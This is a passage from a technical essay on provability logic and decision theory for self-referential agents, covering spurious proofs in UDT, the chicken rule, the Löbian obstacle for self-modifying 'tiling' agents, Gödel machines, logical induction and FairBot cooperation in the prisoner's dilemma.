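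The difficulty comes from K rather than B. On its own, a consistent belief operator without Bp → BBp can satisfy p ↔ ¬Bp. For example, the biconditional holds throughout a model with two worlds, each accessible only from the other, where p is true at only one of them.

### Which fixed points a reflective agent needs

Someone who wants to keep S5 could reply that its language contains no sentences like ψ ↔ (Kψ → A). Ahrenbach answers that such a logic would be too poor to describe human-like agents. He adds that epistemic logicians often include self-referential sentences anyway, when they add common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If x means that A is common knowledge, then

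x ↔ (A ∧ everyone knows x).

This is a fixed point, but it differs from a Löb sentence in that x occurs positively on the right side, whereas in ψ ↔ (Kψ → A) the letter ψ is on the left of an implication and so occurs negatively.

In any finite model, we can always solve an equation for x if x occurs only positively on the right side. We first make x true at every world, then make it false wherever the right side is false. This can make the right side false at more worlds, so we repeat the step. Because x occurs only positively, making it false somewhere never makes the right side true where it was false. We therefore never have to make x true again, and since the model is finite, the process stops, with the equation true at every world. For common knowledge of A, x is then true at exactly the worlds from which every chain of steps along the agents' accessibility relations leads only to worlds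 where A is true.

The equation for a Löb sentence may have no solution. S5 allows a world that sees only itself, and at such a world Kψ has the same truth value as ψ. If A is false there, Kψ → A has the same truth value as ¬ψ, and the equation becomes ψ ↔ ¬ψ. S5 therefore remains consistent when common knowledge is added, but not when Löb sentences are. An agent can reason about common knowledge without having any Löb sentences, so the example does not support Ahrenbach's premise.

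Perlis also argues more directly that people can formulate sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". They can, but formulating a sentence does not require accepting an equivalence about it. The visitor to the island understands the native and can still doubt k ↔ ¬Bk. The agent reaches a contradiction only if his theory includes the equivalence. It does if the theory contains arithmetic and K is a predicate of codes, because the equivalence is then a theorem. Perlis's case for languages that can describe their own expressions therefore supports the premise better than common knowledge does.

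### Whether anyone's beliefs obey the conditions

Even type 1 is a severe idealisation. There are infinitely many tautologies, and *Forever Undecided* admits that a reasoner would need something like immortality to believe them all. Bp means that the reasoner believes p at some time, so a program could still qualify if it ran forever and eventually derived every consequence of its axioms. But at any given moment it would have derived only finitely many sentences, and these would not be closed under modus ponens.

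Reading B as "believes at some time" creates a different problem for people, because they change their minds. *Forever Undecided* counts a reasoner as inconsistent if the set of everything he ever believes is inconsistent. By this standard, someone who believes p on Monday and ¬p on Tuesday is inconsistent, and if he is of type 1, he believes every sentence at some time.

Perlis makes a related objection to S5 and similar theories, which treat knowledge and belief as fixed, with no mistakes and no new information. He gives the example of an agent with exactly two beliefs who notices this and comes to believe that it has exactly two. The new belief is its third, so it is false, though a belief that it has at least two would have been true. Likewise, an agent that believes it does not believe p should give up this belief once it comes to believe p. Smullyan's B cannot represent a reasoner giving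 up a belief, because it covers everything the reasoner ever believes.

A program that searches for proofs in PA satisfies the derivability conditions if we count everything it would eventually prove as its beliefs. There is evidence that human beings fail at least one of the conditions for type G. Just as PA would be inconsistent if it proved that even one sentence is unprovable in PA, a type G reasoner who believed that he would never believe some particular sentence would be inconsistent and believe everything. But a person can be sure that she will never believe the Earth is flat without believing everything.

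## Agents that prove things about their own actions

A program that searches for proofs in PA can also act on what it finds. Suppose a program A must choose an action, and a second program U, the "universe", runs A and computes a payoff from its choice. A has the source code of both programs, including its own, which the recursion theorem makes possible. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form

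A = a → U = u,

where A and U stand for the outputs of the two programs. We can read this as "if I take action a, my payoff is u". The agent then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

This is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT is meant for situations where the world may depend on the output of the agent's algorithm, not only on what the agent physically causes (Benson-Tilsen 2014, *UDT with Known Search Order*). The standard example is Newcomb's problem. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box containing $1,000. In Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), U runs A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice. PA can prove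 from the code of U that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so an agent that acts on these proofs takes one box.

The agent's choice depends on what PA proves, and the sentences the agent tries to prove mention that choice. "The agent takes a" is therefore equivalent to a statement about provability in which the same sentence occurs inside a box. The sentence is a fixed point, and we can use G to find out what the agent does.

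### Choosing between 5 and 10 dollars

Now suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and U simply returns the amount taken. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, consider the following program:

1. Search for proofs of sentences of the form (A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y), where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
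2. If the search finds such a proof with x > y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes 5, even though the rule looks safe because the agent needs a proof that 5 is better before taking it. Let φ be the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0".

1. Suppose PA proves φ. Then the agent finds a proof of φ and takes 5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of φ is true. It does not take 10, so the second half is a conditional with a false antecedent, which is also true.
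3. PA can carry out this reasoning from the source code, so it proves □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
5. So the agent finds a proof of φ and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is a valid proof of a true sentence, but φ is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking for longer does not help. The agent never takes 10, so it never observes the outcome of doing so.

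The fixed-point equation is simple if we ignore the time limit. Let p be "the agent takes 5". PA proves that U = A, so it proves that φ is equivalent to p. The other sentences with x > y imply that the agent takes neither bill, which PA refutes. The agent therefore takes 5 exactly when PA proves p:

p ↔ □p.

So "I take 5" is a Henkin sentence, and PA proves it.

### What the argument assumes

Step 1 assumes that the agent finds a proof of φ if one exists. This holds for an agent with a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. No computer program can do the same, and a search with a time limit may stop too early. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*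 (2026) weakens an assumption behind this kind of theorem. The earlier assumption was that if a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that fact with a second proof whose length is linear in ℓ. The weaker assumption allows the second proof's length to be polynomial in ℓ. The problem therefore remains when a sufficiently long search replaces the oracle.

The program above also treats the two bills differently, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it takes 10 by default and needs a proof to take 5. If the agent instead compares the first payoffs it proves for each action, the result depends on the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen analyses this case. If PA proves that the agent takes 5, it also proves A = 10 → U = 0, because the antecedent is refutable. But PA proves A = 10 → U = 10 too, directly from the code of U. To conclude that the agent takes 5, PA must therefore prove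 that the agent finds the proof with payoff 0 first. If the argument worked for every order, a similar argument would prove that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs. The agent keeps the first payoff on each list that PA proves. This is the true payoff unless PA refutes the action, in which case PA proves every payoff on the list and the agent keeps the first one. It follows from his theorem that the agent takes 5 exactly when the first payoff listed for 10 is less than both 5 and the first payoff listed for 5. For example, it takes 5 if the list for 5 starts with 5 and the list for 10 starts with 0, but it takes 10 if both lists start with 0.

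Spurious proofs can be short, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so searching for short proofs first may not keep an agent from finding one. The precaution seems natural here because the correct payoffs follow from a few lines of code, but if the code of U were harder to analyse, the correct proofs might be longer than the spurious ones.

Checking that proofs are valid does not help either. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, the agent checks proofs it receives from a separate, malicious search program. The program ignores the straightforward proofs and gives the agent a spurious one. This proof is valid, so it passes the check and the agent acts on it.

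### Taking any action it proves it will not take

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." This became known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Slepnev's agent with an oracle follows it:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
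3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

To see why this blocks the bad proof, suppose PA proves that taking 10 pays 0. PA also proves that taking 10 pays 10, so it proves that the agent does not take 10. By step 1, the agent then takes an action that PA has proved it does not take. So PA has proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore never finds the bad proof, and it takes 10.

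The modal equation shows how the rule changes the problem. Let p again be "the agent takes 5", and suppose that step 1 checks 5 before 10. If PA refutes p, the agent takes 5. In every other case it takes 10, either by the rule or because 10 has the higher payoff. So

p ↔ □¬p.

This is the equation for "I am refutable", whose solution is □⊥. The agent takes 5 if and only if PA is inconsistent. It actually takes 10, but PA cannot prove this.

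The rule needs a sound theory, and a consistent one is not always enough. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA proves ⊥", and suppose an agent uses T and checks 10 before 5. Let p be "I take 5", and let □ mean provability in T. The agent takes 5 exactly when T refutes p and does not prove p, so p ↔ (□¬p ∧ ¬□p). Since T proves □⊥, it also proves □p, and therefore refutes p. But T is consistent, so it does not prove p. The agent therefore finds that T refutes p, and takes 5.

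Benson-Tilsen shows that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable in his model. If the agent does not know the payoffs in advance, it can guarantee the best one only by starting every list with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. If PA then proved that the agent would not take some action, that action would look at least as good as any other. He still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

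### The agent as a pair of modal equations

Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates such programs into modal formulas. The agent there looks for a proof of the highest payoff first. In the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, it works as follows:

1. If PA proves that taking 10 pays 10, take 10.
2. If PA proves that taking 5 pays 10, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 5.

Let a be "the agent takes 10" and u be "the payoff is 10". The programs for the agent and the universe give the equations

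- a ↔ □(a → u)
- u ↔ a

Substituting a for u in the first equation gives a ↔ □(a → a). The right side is a theorem of G, so a is equivalent to ⊤ and the agent takes 10. This derivation needs neither Löb's theorem nor an explicit chicken rule, even though the default action is 5.

When there are more actions and payoffs, we use a letter for each. The agent can prove things about U but cannot run it, because U would then run the agent again and neither would finish. The agent's equations must therefore be modalised in the payoff letters. U can run the agent, so action letters may occur outside boxes in the equations for U. After we substitute the equations for U into those for the agent, every action letter is inside a box. The fixed-point theorem then gives a unique solution without letters, and we can calculate the agent's action using ranks.

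This agent tests the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, looking for an action that provably leads to each one. Suppose the best action leads to payoff u and PA proves this. The agent then stops at u or a higher payoff, with a proof that the action it takes leads to a payoff of at least u. Since PA is sound, the agent gets at least u. Spurious proofs may still exist, but they do no harm, because the agent acts on a proved conditional and makes its antecedent true by acting. The original agent also relied on a conditional about an action it did not take. That conditional was true because its antecedent was false, whatever payoff the action would have led to.

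### Where the modal agent does badly

The guarantee fails if PA cannot prove what the best action yields. Suppose "left" yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, "right" yields 0 if PA is consistent and 10 otherwise, and the agent goes right by default. PA cannot prove that left yields 10, so the agent goes right and gets 0. If the agent can also use ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, it goes left.

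A similar change works whenever the payoff depends only on the agent's action and G can prove that it does. On any such problem, the agent gets the best payoff if it uses PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥ for a large enough n, because ¬□ⁿ⊥ settles every formula that has no sentence letters and has boxes nested at most n deep. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves more generally that, on these problems, the modal agent does at least as well as any other modal decision theory, provided its proof system can prove what the other would do and what payoff would result.

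However, no single theory is enough for all of these problems. For any modal agent, the fixed-point theorem gives a problem in which the action this agent takes in that problem yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent gets 5, while a program that always takes a different action gets 10.

Modal agents do worse when the payoff depends on what PA can prove about them. Suppose one problem pays only if PA proves that the agent goes left, and another pays only if PA proves that it goes right. A program that always goes in the required direction succeeds in either problem, but no modal agent succeeds in both. At rank 0 all boxed formulas are true, so the agent does the same thing in both problems. PA can therefore prove that if the agent acts differently in the two problems, then PA is consistent. If the agent succeeded in both, PA would prove that it acts differently, and so would prove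 its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

A variant of the choice between $5 and $10 is harder to dismiss as a trick. Taking $5 always pays $5. Taking $10 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, in which case it pays nothing. If PA is sound, it cannot prove this about an agent that does take the $10, so a program that always takes the $10 gets $10.

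The modal agent takes 10 if PA proves that doing so pays 10. Its other tests make no difference here, so with a for "the agent takes 10" the equation is

a ↔ □(a → ¬□¬a).

Replacing a by ⊤ on the right gives □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. So the agent takes 10 only if PA is inconsistent, and it actually takes 5. PA also proves that taking 10 yields 0, since a implies □⊥ and □⊥ implies □¬a. This proof is not spurious in the earlier sense, because PA does not refute a, but the conditional it establishes seems to give the wrong answer about what would happen if the agent took 10.

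### Whether a provable conditional can express "what would happen if"

The arrow in A = 10 → U = 0 is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. In a deterministic universe without oracles, PA can prove what the agent does by running the programs, and then it proves every conditional that assumes a different action. Slepnev calls such conditionals "silly" and says the bigger problem is to state exactly how they differ from "serious" ones.

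The discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* contains several attempts to deal with silly conditionals. One calls a conditional silly if refuting its antecedent or proving its consequent takes a shorter proof than proving the conditional. Slepnev replies that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer. Another counts a conditional as serious if we can prove it without knowing anything about the agent's code, but this is probably too strict. A third makes the agent act at random with a very small probability, so that no action is impossible. In Newcomb's problem, this requires the predictor's copy of the agent to make the same random choice as the agent, an assumption Slepnev considers too strong.

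According to Demski and Garrabrant, most existing accounts of counterfactuals are unsuitable replacements for the material conditional, because an agent sometimes has to reason about what is logically impossible. In the accounts of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, for example, "if A were the case, B would be" depends on the closest possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is true whatever B is. Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept this result, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent contribution to the debate.

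An exchange under *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* suggests that people may not agree on what the question is. One participant imagines two possible worlds, only one of which turns out to be actual. The agent considers and chooses 5 in one world and 10 in the other. The second participant asks about an agent that in fact takes 5 and imagines taking 10. The same ambiguity affects the problem that punishes whatever a given agent does. A different program would have done better there, but this agent would not necessarily have done better by acting differently, because the problem is defined by what this agent does.

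*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) claims that provability supplies "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". For the modal agent, "if I took a, I would get u" means that u is the payoff in every model of PA in which the agent takes a. This works well when the payoff depends only on the action, because each action then has the same payoff in those models as in the actual world. The second version of the choice between 5 and 10 dollars counts against the claim in general. There, the agent takes 10 only in nonstandard models where □⊥ is true, and the payoff for taking 10 in those models is 0.

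Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain that it will not take 10, the probability of getting $10 given that it takes 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this rule may only make that probability infinitesimal. He thinks a theory of reasoning for agents that do not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may be more promising.

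*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead specifies what an agent should expect after an action that its current policy gives probability 0. The agent concludes that if it took the action, it would be in a different universe. The modal agent's reasoning has a similar result, since the only models in which it takes the rejected action may be ones where PA is inconsistent. In both approaches, the predicted consequences of an action depend on which other world the agent considers, and that world may differ from its own in more than the action.

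## Agents that must trust their own proofs

A program may be able to write another program that will act on its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents". Their agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same question, since the rewritten program is also a successor. A design "tiles" if agents of that design are willing to build more of them. The most obvious design does not tile because of Löb's theorem, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

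In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post about the draft, Yudkowsky explains that each self-modification should not add a significant independent chance of catastrophe, though he did not expect proofs to give absolute safety. If an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 63%.

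### The step that needs reflection

Let T be the theory in which the agent looks for proofs, and let Safe(b) mean that action b is safe. The parent considers building a child that takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It tries to prove in T that building the child is safe:

1. From the child's code, the child takes an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T.
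2. So if the child takes b, then □Safe(b).
3. □Safe(b) → Safe(b). (This is reflection.)
4. So whatever action the child takes is safe.
5. Building the child does no other harm, so building it is safe.

The parent needs step 3 for every action the child might take, because it does not know which one the child will choose. If the design must work for any goal, Safe can be any property, so the parent needs □φ → φ for every sentence φ.

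If we believe that T is sound, we accept step 3 and would use it to justify the parent's rule. But by Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for an action b only if it proves Safe(b). If T proved step 3 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, although Solovay's G′ contains this schema.

In *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant had proposed requiring a safety proof for each modification, accepting that this would exclude some safe modifications that have no proof. The reply was that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, starts from exactly this proposal and is not worried about those exclusions. The more serious problem is that the rule also excludes a successor that merely follows the same rule.

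*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more detailed agent of this type. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component may suggest another action, with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. To approve a successor with the same architecture, the agent must again infer that a comparison of expected utilities is true from the fact that the successor has proved it. If one theory could justify all these inferences from its own proofs, it would prove that no possible action is worse than the successor's default.

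If the parent could work out in advance what the child will do, it could prove directly that this particular action is safe and would not need reflection. But a child whose every choice the parent can predict gives the parent little that it could not have computed itself. Fallenstein and Soares therefore ask, in their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* (named after the novelist Vernor Vinge), how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. In the five steps above, the parent uses only the child's rule and does not simulate the child. This is why the argument can cover smarter successors and why it needs step 3.

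### Three generations

A theory can prove reflection for a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In modal terms, PA+n is PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥. For example, PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, which means that □□⊥ is true. The consistency of PA+1 is therefore ¬□□⊥.

Suppose that "safe" means that no disaster ever happens, and that a computer can check for each time t whether an action leads to a disaster at t. Then the consistency of PA+2 is enough for step 3. If PA+2 proves that an action is safe, but the action leads to a disaster at some time t, then PA can prove by calculation that the action leads to a disaster at t. PA+2 can prove this too, so PA+2 is inconsistent. PA+3 can carry out this argument, and it has the axiom that PA+2 is consistent. So PA+3 proves that if PA+2 proves an action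 safe, the action is safe.

The generations now go as follows:

1. The first agent uses PA+3. It can prove that a child who acts only on proofs in PA+2 is safe, so it builds this child.
2. The child uses PA+2. It cannot justify a copy of itself in this way, because PA+2 does not prove its own consistency. It can justify a grandchild that uses PA+1.
3. The grandchild uses PA+1, and can justify only a successor that uses PA.

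PA proves reflection for IΣ₁, so the line of successors can continue a little below PA, but each successor must still use a weaker theory than its parent.

Consistency may not be enough for safety claims of other forms. Fallenstein and Soares start with the set theory ZFC as T₀ and obtain each Tₙ₊₁ by adding the reflection schema for Tₙ. These theories are all consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set, exists. An agent that begins with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution satisfactory.

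The agent could begin with PA+n for an enormous n, such as 10¹⁰⁰. That allows far more rewrites than any agent could make, and all these theories give the same results in ordinary arithmetic. I see no practical objection to this for a single line of successors, apart from the need to accept the first axiom. But it does not help two agents that must trust each other's proofs, because each would need a larger n than the other.

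### Putting things off

An agent given an axiom that its own proofs can be trusted may put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the procrastination paradox, which they explain without any details of formal logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation, with the same code, at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the button will be pressed, so it concludes that it can wait. It reasons like this at every step, so it never presses the button.

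We can write the problem as a modal equation. Let q mean that if the agent waits now, the button will be pressed later. Suppose the agent waits if T proves q and presses the button otherwise, and ignore limits on the search for proofs. Since the situation never changes, the agent makes the same decision at every step. If T proves q, the agent waits forever, and q is false. If T does not prove q, the agent will press the button at the next step, and q is true. So

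q ↔ ¬□q,

and q is a Gödel sentence.

If T is PA, q is true but PA does not prove it, so the agent presses the button at once. Waiting for one step would have been harmless, but the agent cannot prove that. If T also proved □q → q, it would prove q by Löb's theorem, and therefore □q and ¬q. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A theory that removes the obstacle must therefore avoid the paradox in some other way.

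### Trusting less

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains a way to keep one theory for all generations, by letting trust decrease with a number that the theory leaves unspecified. We add a constant κ to PA and, for every formula φ, an axiom of the form

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in the new theory. So if κ is positive and the theory proves something about κ, then it is true of κ − 1.

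These axioms are true whichever natural number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they are trivially true. If the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, so the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1.

Suppose the agent acts only on proofs that its action leads to no disaster within κ steps. Its child has the same theory and rule, so the child will have such a proof for its own action. If κ is positive, the parent can use the axiom to infer that the κ − 1 steps after the child takes over are safe. If building the child takes one safe step, that makes κ safe steps in all. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore build the child, and the child can build its own successor by the same argument.

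The theory never gets weaker, and since κ can be any number, we can conclude that no disaster ever happens, but the agents cannot. Their theory does not even prove κ > 0. If it did, it would also prove its own consistency, because substituting ⊥ for φ turns the axiom into κ > 0 → ¬□⊥. The agents are like the visitor to Smullyan's island who cannot believe in his own consistency.

Another approach limits trust to certain statements. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves reflection for the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, for sentences of the form "for every t, ψ(t)", where a computer can decide ψ(t) for each t. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, since no theory in the sequence proves reflection for itself. An agent using these theories can justify an unlimited number of rewrites, but it can trust its successors only about claims of this form, such as "for every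 t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". This excludes the claim that a button will eventually be pressed.

The restriction is less severe than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that wants a high total payoff over all future times but weights later payoffs less, so that the weights have a finite sum. Payoffs after any given time can then add only a limited amount to the total, so they can rewrite "this action has at least as high a total payoff as the default" as a claim about all finite stretches of time, which has the required form.

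*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) lets the successor think but not act. The first agent then only has to trust a particular judgement that some action is permitted, rather than give a general permission in advance. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that some parts of its code are off limits. The restriction avoids the hardest form of the problem, but the first agent no longer delegates its decisions, which was the purpose of building a successor. Ahrenbach's logics weaken the laws of belief instead.

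*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) revisits the very simple case of a program that has to answer one of two questions. The program accepts successors that are provably safe but fails to prove its own safety. A small change to the setup restores its self-trust.

### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a well-known earlier design, appears to do what the Löbian obstacle rules out. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher. It runs an initial program while searching for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more utility than carrying on unchanged, and it makes the rewrite if it finds such a proof. Schmidhuber (2005) claimed that these rewrites are globally optimal, subject to Gödel's limits on provability. He added that these limits "should not worry us", because if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, humans cannot do much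 about it either.

A reader of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* asked whether Schmidhuber's group had overlooked the obstacle or found a way round it. The answer, quoting a version of Fallenstein and Soares's paper, was that Gödel machines do run into it. Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose default action is to turn into another Gödel machine, with staying the same as a special case. This causes two difficulties.

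Suppose a Gödel machine considers a rewrite that slightly changes its proof searcher. To show that the new machine will make only useful rewrites, the old one must trust proofs in the theory they share, which requires reflection.

The second concerns the old machine, because the proof has to compare the rewrite with carrying on unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a "proof" in favour of any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that carrying on would turn out at least as well as the rewrite, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

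Schmidhuber's remark predates this objection and does not answer it. Humans can justify a slight change to the proof searcher by the same belief in the theory's soundness that made us trust the machine in the first place. On the other hand, Fallenstein and Soares show only that their own way of justifying rewrites fails for Gödel machines, so such a machine might still find a useful rewrite by some other argument.

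### Whether the obstacle matters only for provers

An agent that acts only on proofs is an extreme idealisation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that such an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but if its goal concerns the world, it needs prior probabilities for what it will observe and for whether its memory is reliable, and these priors are arbitrary.

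Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but reply that it is a natural one for reasoning about source code. They say self-improving systems will probably use it when they need very high confidence in some property of a successor's code. This seems a good answer to the objection about proofs in general, but it does not show that the successor must itself act only on proofs, the condition that makes step 3 a case of reflection.

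The derivation of Löb's theorem fails when probabilities replace proofs. Suppose □A means that the agent gives A a probability of at least 99%. If it gives 99% to both A → B and A, it may give B only 98%, which violates D2. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In a reply on the page *Seeking Collaborators*, a researcher says they lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

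However, self-trust is not necessarily safe when Löb's theorem fails. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein later showed that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proofs. The informal argument about the button requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, however that reasoning works. I think Fallenstein's result is the best evidence that the subject concerns more than idealised provers, although it is evidence about the paradox, not the obstacle.

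Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a more developed theory of this type. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes more. The main requirement is that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. This implies that the inductor approximately trusts its later self. If it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it now gives that sentence roughly 90% or more. It also handles fixed points, such as a sentence equivalent to "the inductor's current probability for this sentence is below 50%", whose probability approaches 50%.

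These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. That is a serious problem for UDT, because a UDT agent does what it would have committed to before it learned anything. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) report that logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of UDT, and that an earlier attempt to add what is missing produced no tiling theorem.

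Their own theorems are about agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. The simplest theorem concerns a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, at once. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it and has the same expected utility. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it has settled all its later choices in advance, so it does not need to trust a successor that it cannot predict.

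An earlier version of UDT, which chooses each action separately, can have a reason to modify itself. Suppose such an agent must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, so it would do better to modify itself to always press green.

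Demski and colleagues prove that this version does not strictly prefer self-modification under certain assumptions. These include that there are no such coordination problems, and that each modification changes only one other decision and does not trigger further modifications. The agent knows the rule it will use to choose later, but not what it will choose, so this theorem does involve trust in a successor that the agent cannot predict.

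The strongest assumption is that the agent's estimate of the value of its later choices is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew which action would be best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say that the assumption almost violates the requirement that the successor be unpredictable. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

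A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption by allowing the estimate to be too low by ε. The error does not grow during the proof, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. For the agent to stop preferring self-modification altogether, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the later decisions that its modifications could change.

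## Agents that cooperate because they can prove cooperation

Two agents that can read each other's code can act on proofs about each other. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. With the payoffs Critch uses, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating.

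Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Researchers call this setting open-source game theory. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program, because it would face defection. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. But an extra comment in one copy makes both defect. If each program instead ran the other to see what it does, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

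### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mihály Bárász and five colleagues, bases cooperation on proofs instead. Its simplest agent, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. As in the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, we ignore limits on the proof search for now. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

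Let two FairBots play each other, perhaps written by different people. Let p mean that the first cooperates and q that the second does. Then PA proves

- p ↔ □q
- q ↔ □p

Each program waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, so we might expect both to defect. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate:

1. □(p ∧ q) → □p ∧ □q, by distribution.
2. □p ∧ □q → p ∧ q, from the two equations.
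3. □(p ∧ q) → p ∧ q, from lines 1 and 2.
4. p ∧ q, by Löb's theorem.

We get the same answer with ranks. At rank 0 every boxed formula is true, so p and q are both true. If p and q are true at all ranks below n, then □p and □q are true at rank n, so p and q are true there too. By induction, both are true at every rank.

PA's proof of the equations rules out mutual defection, although it looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. If p and q are false, PA does not prove them, so both equations hold. But equations that PA proves must hold at every rank, and these fail at rank 0 if p and q are false.

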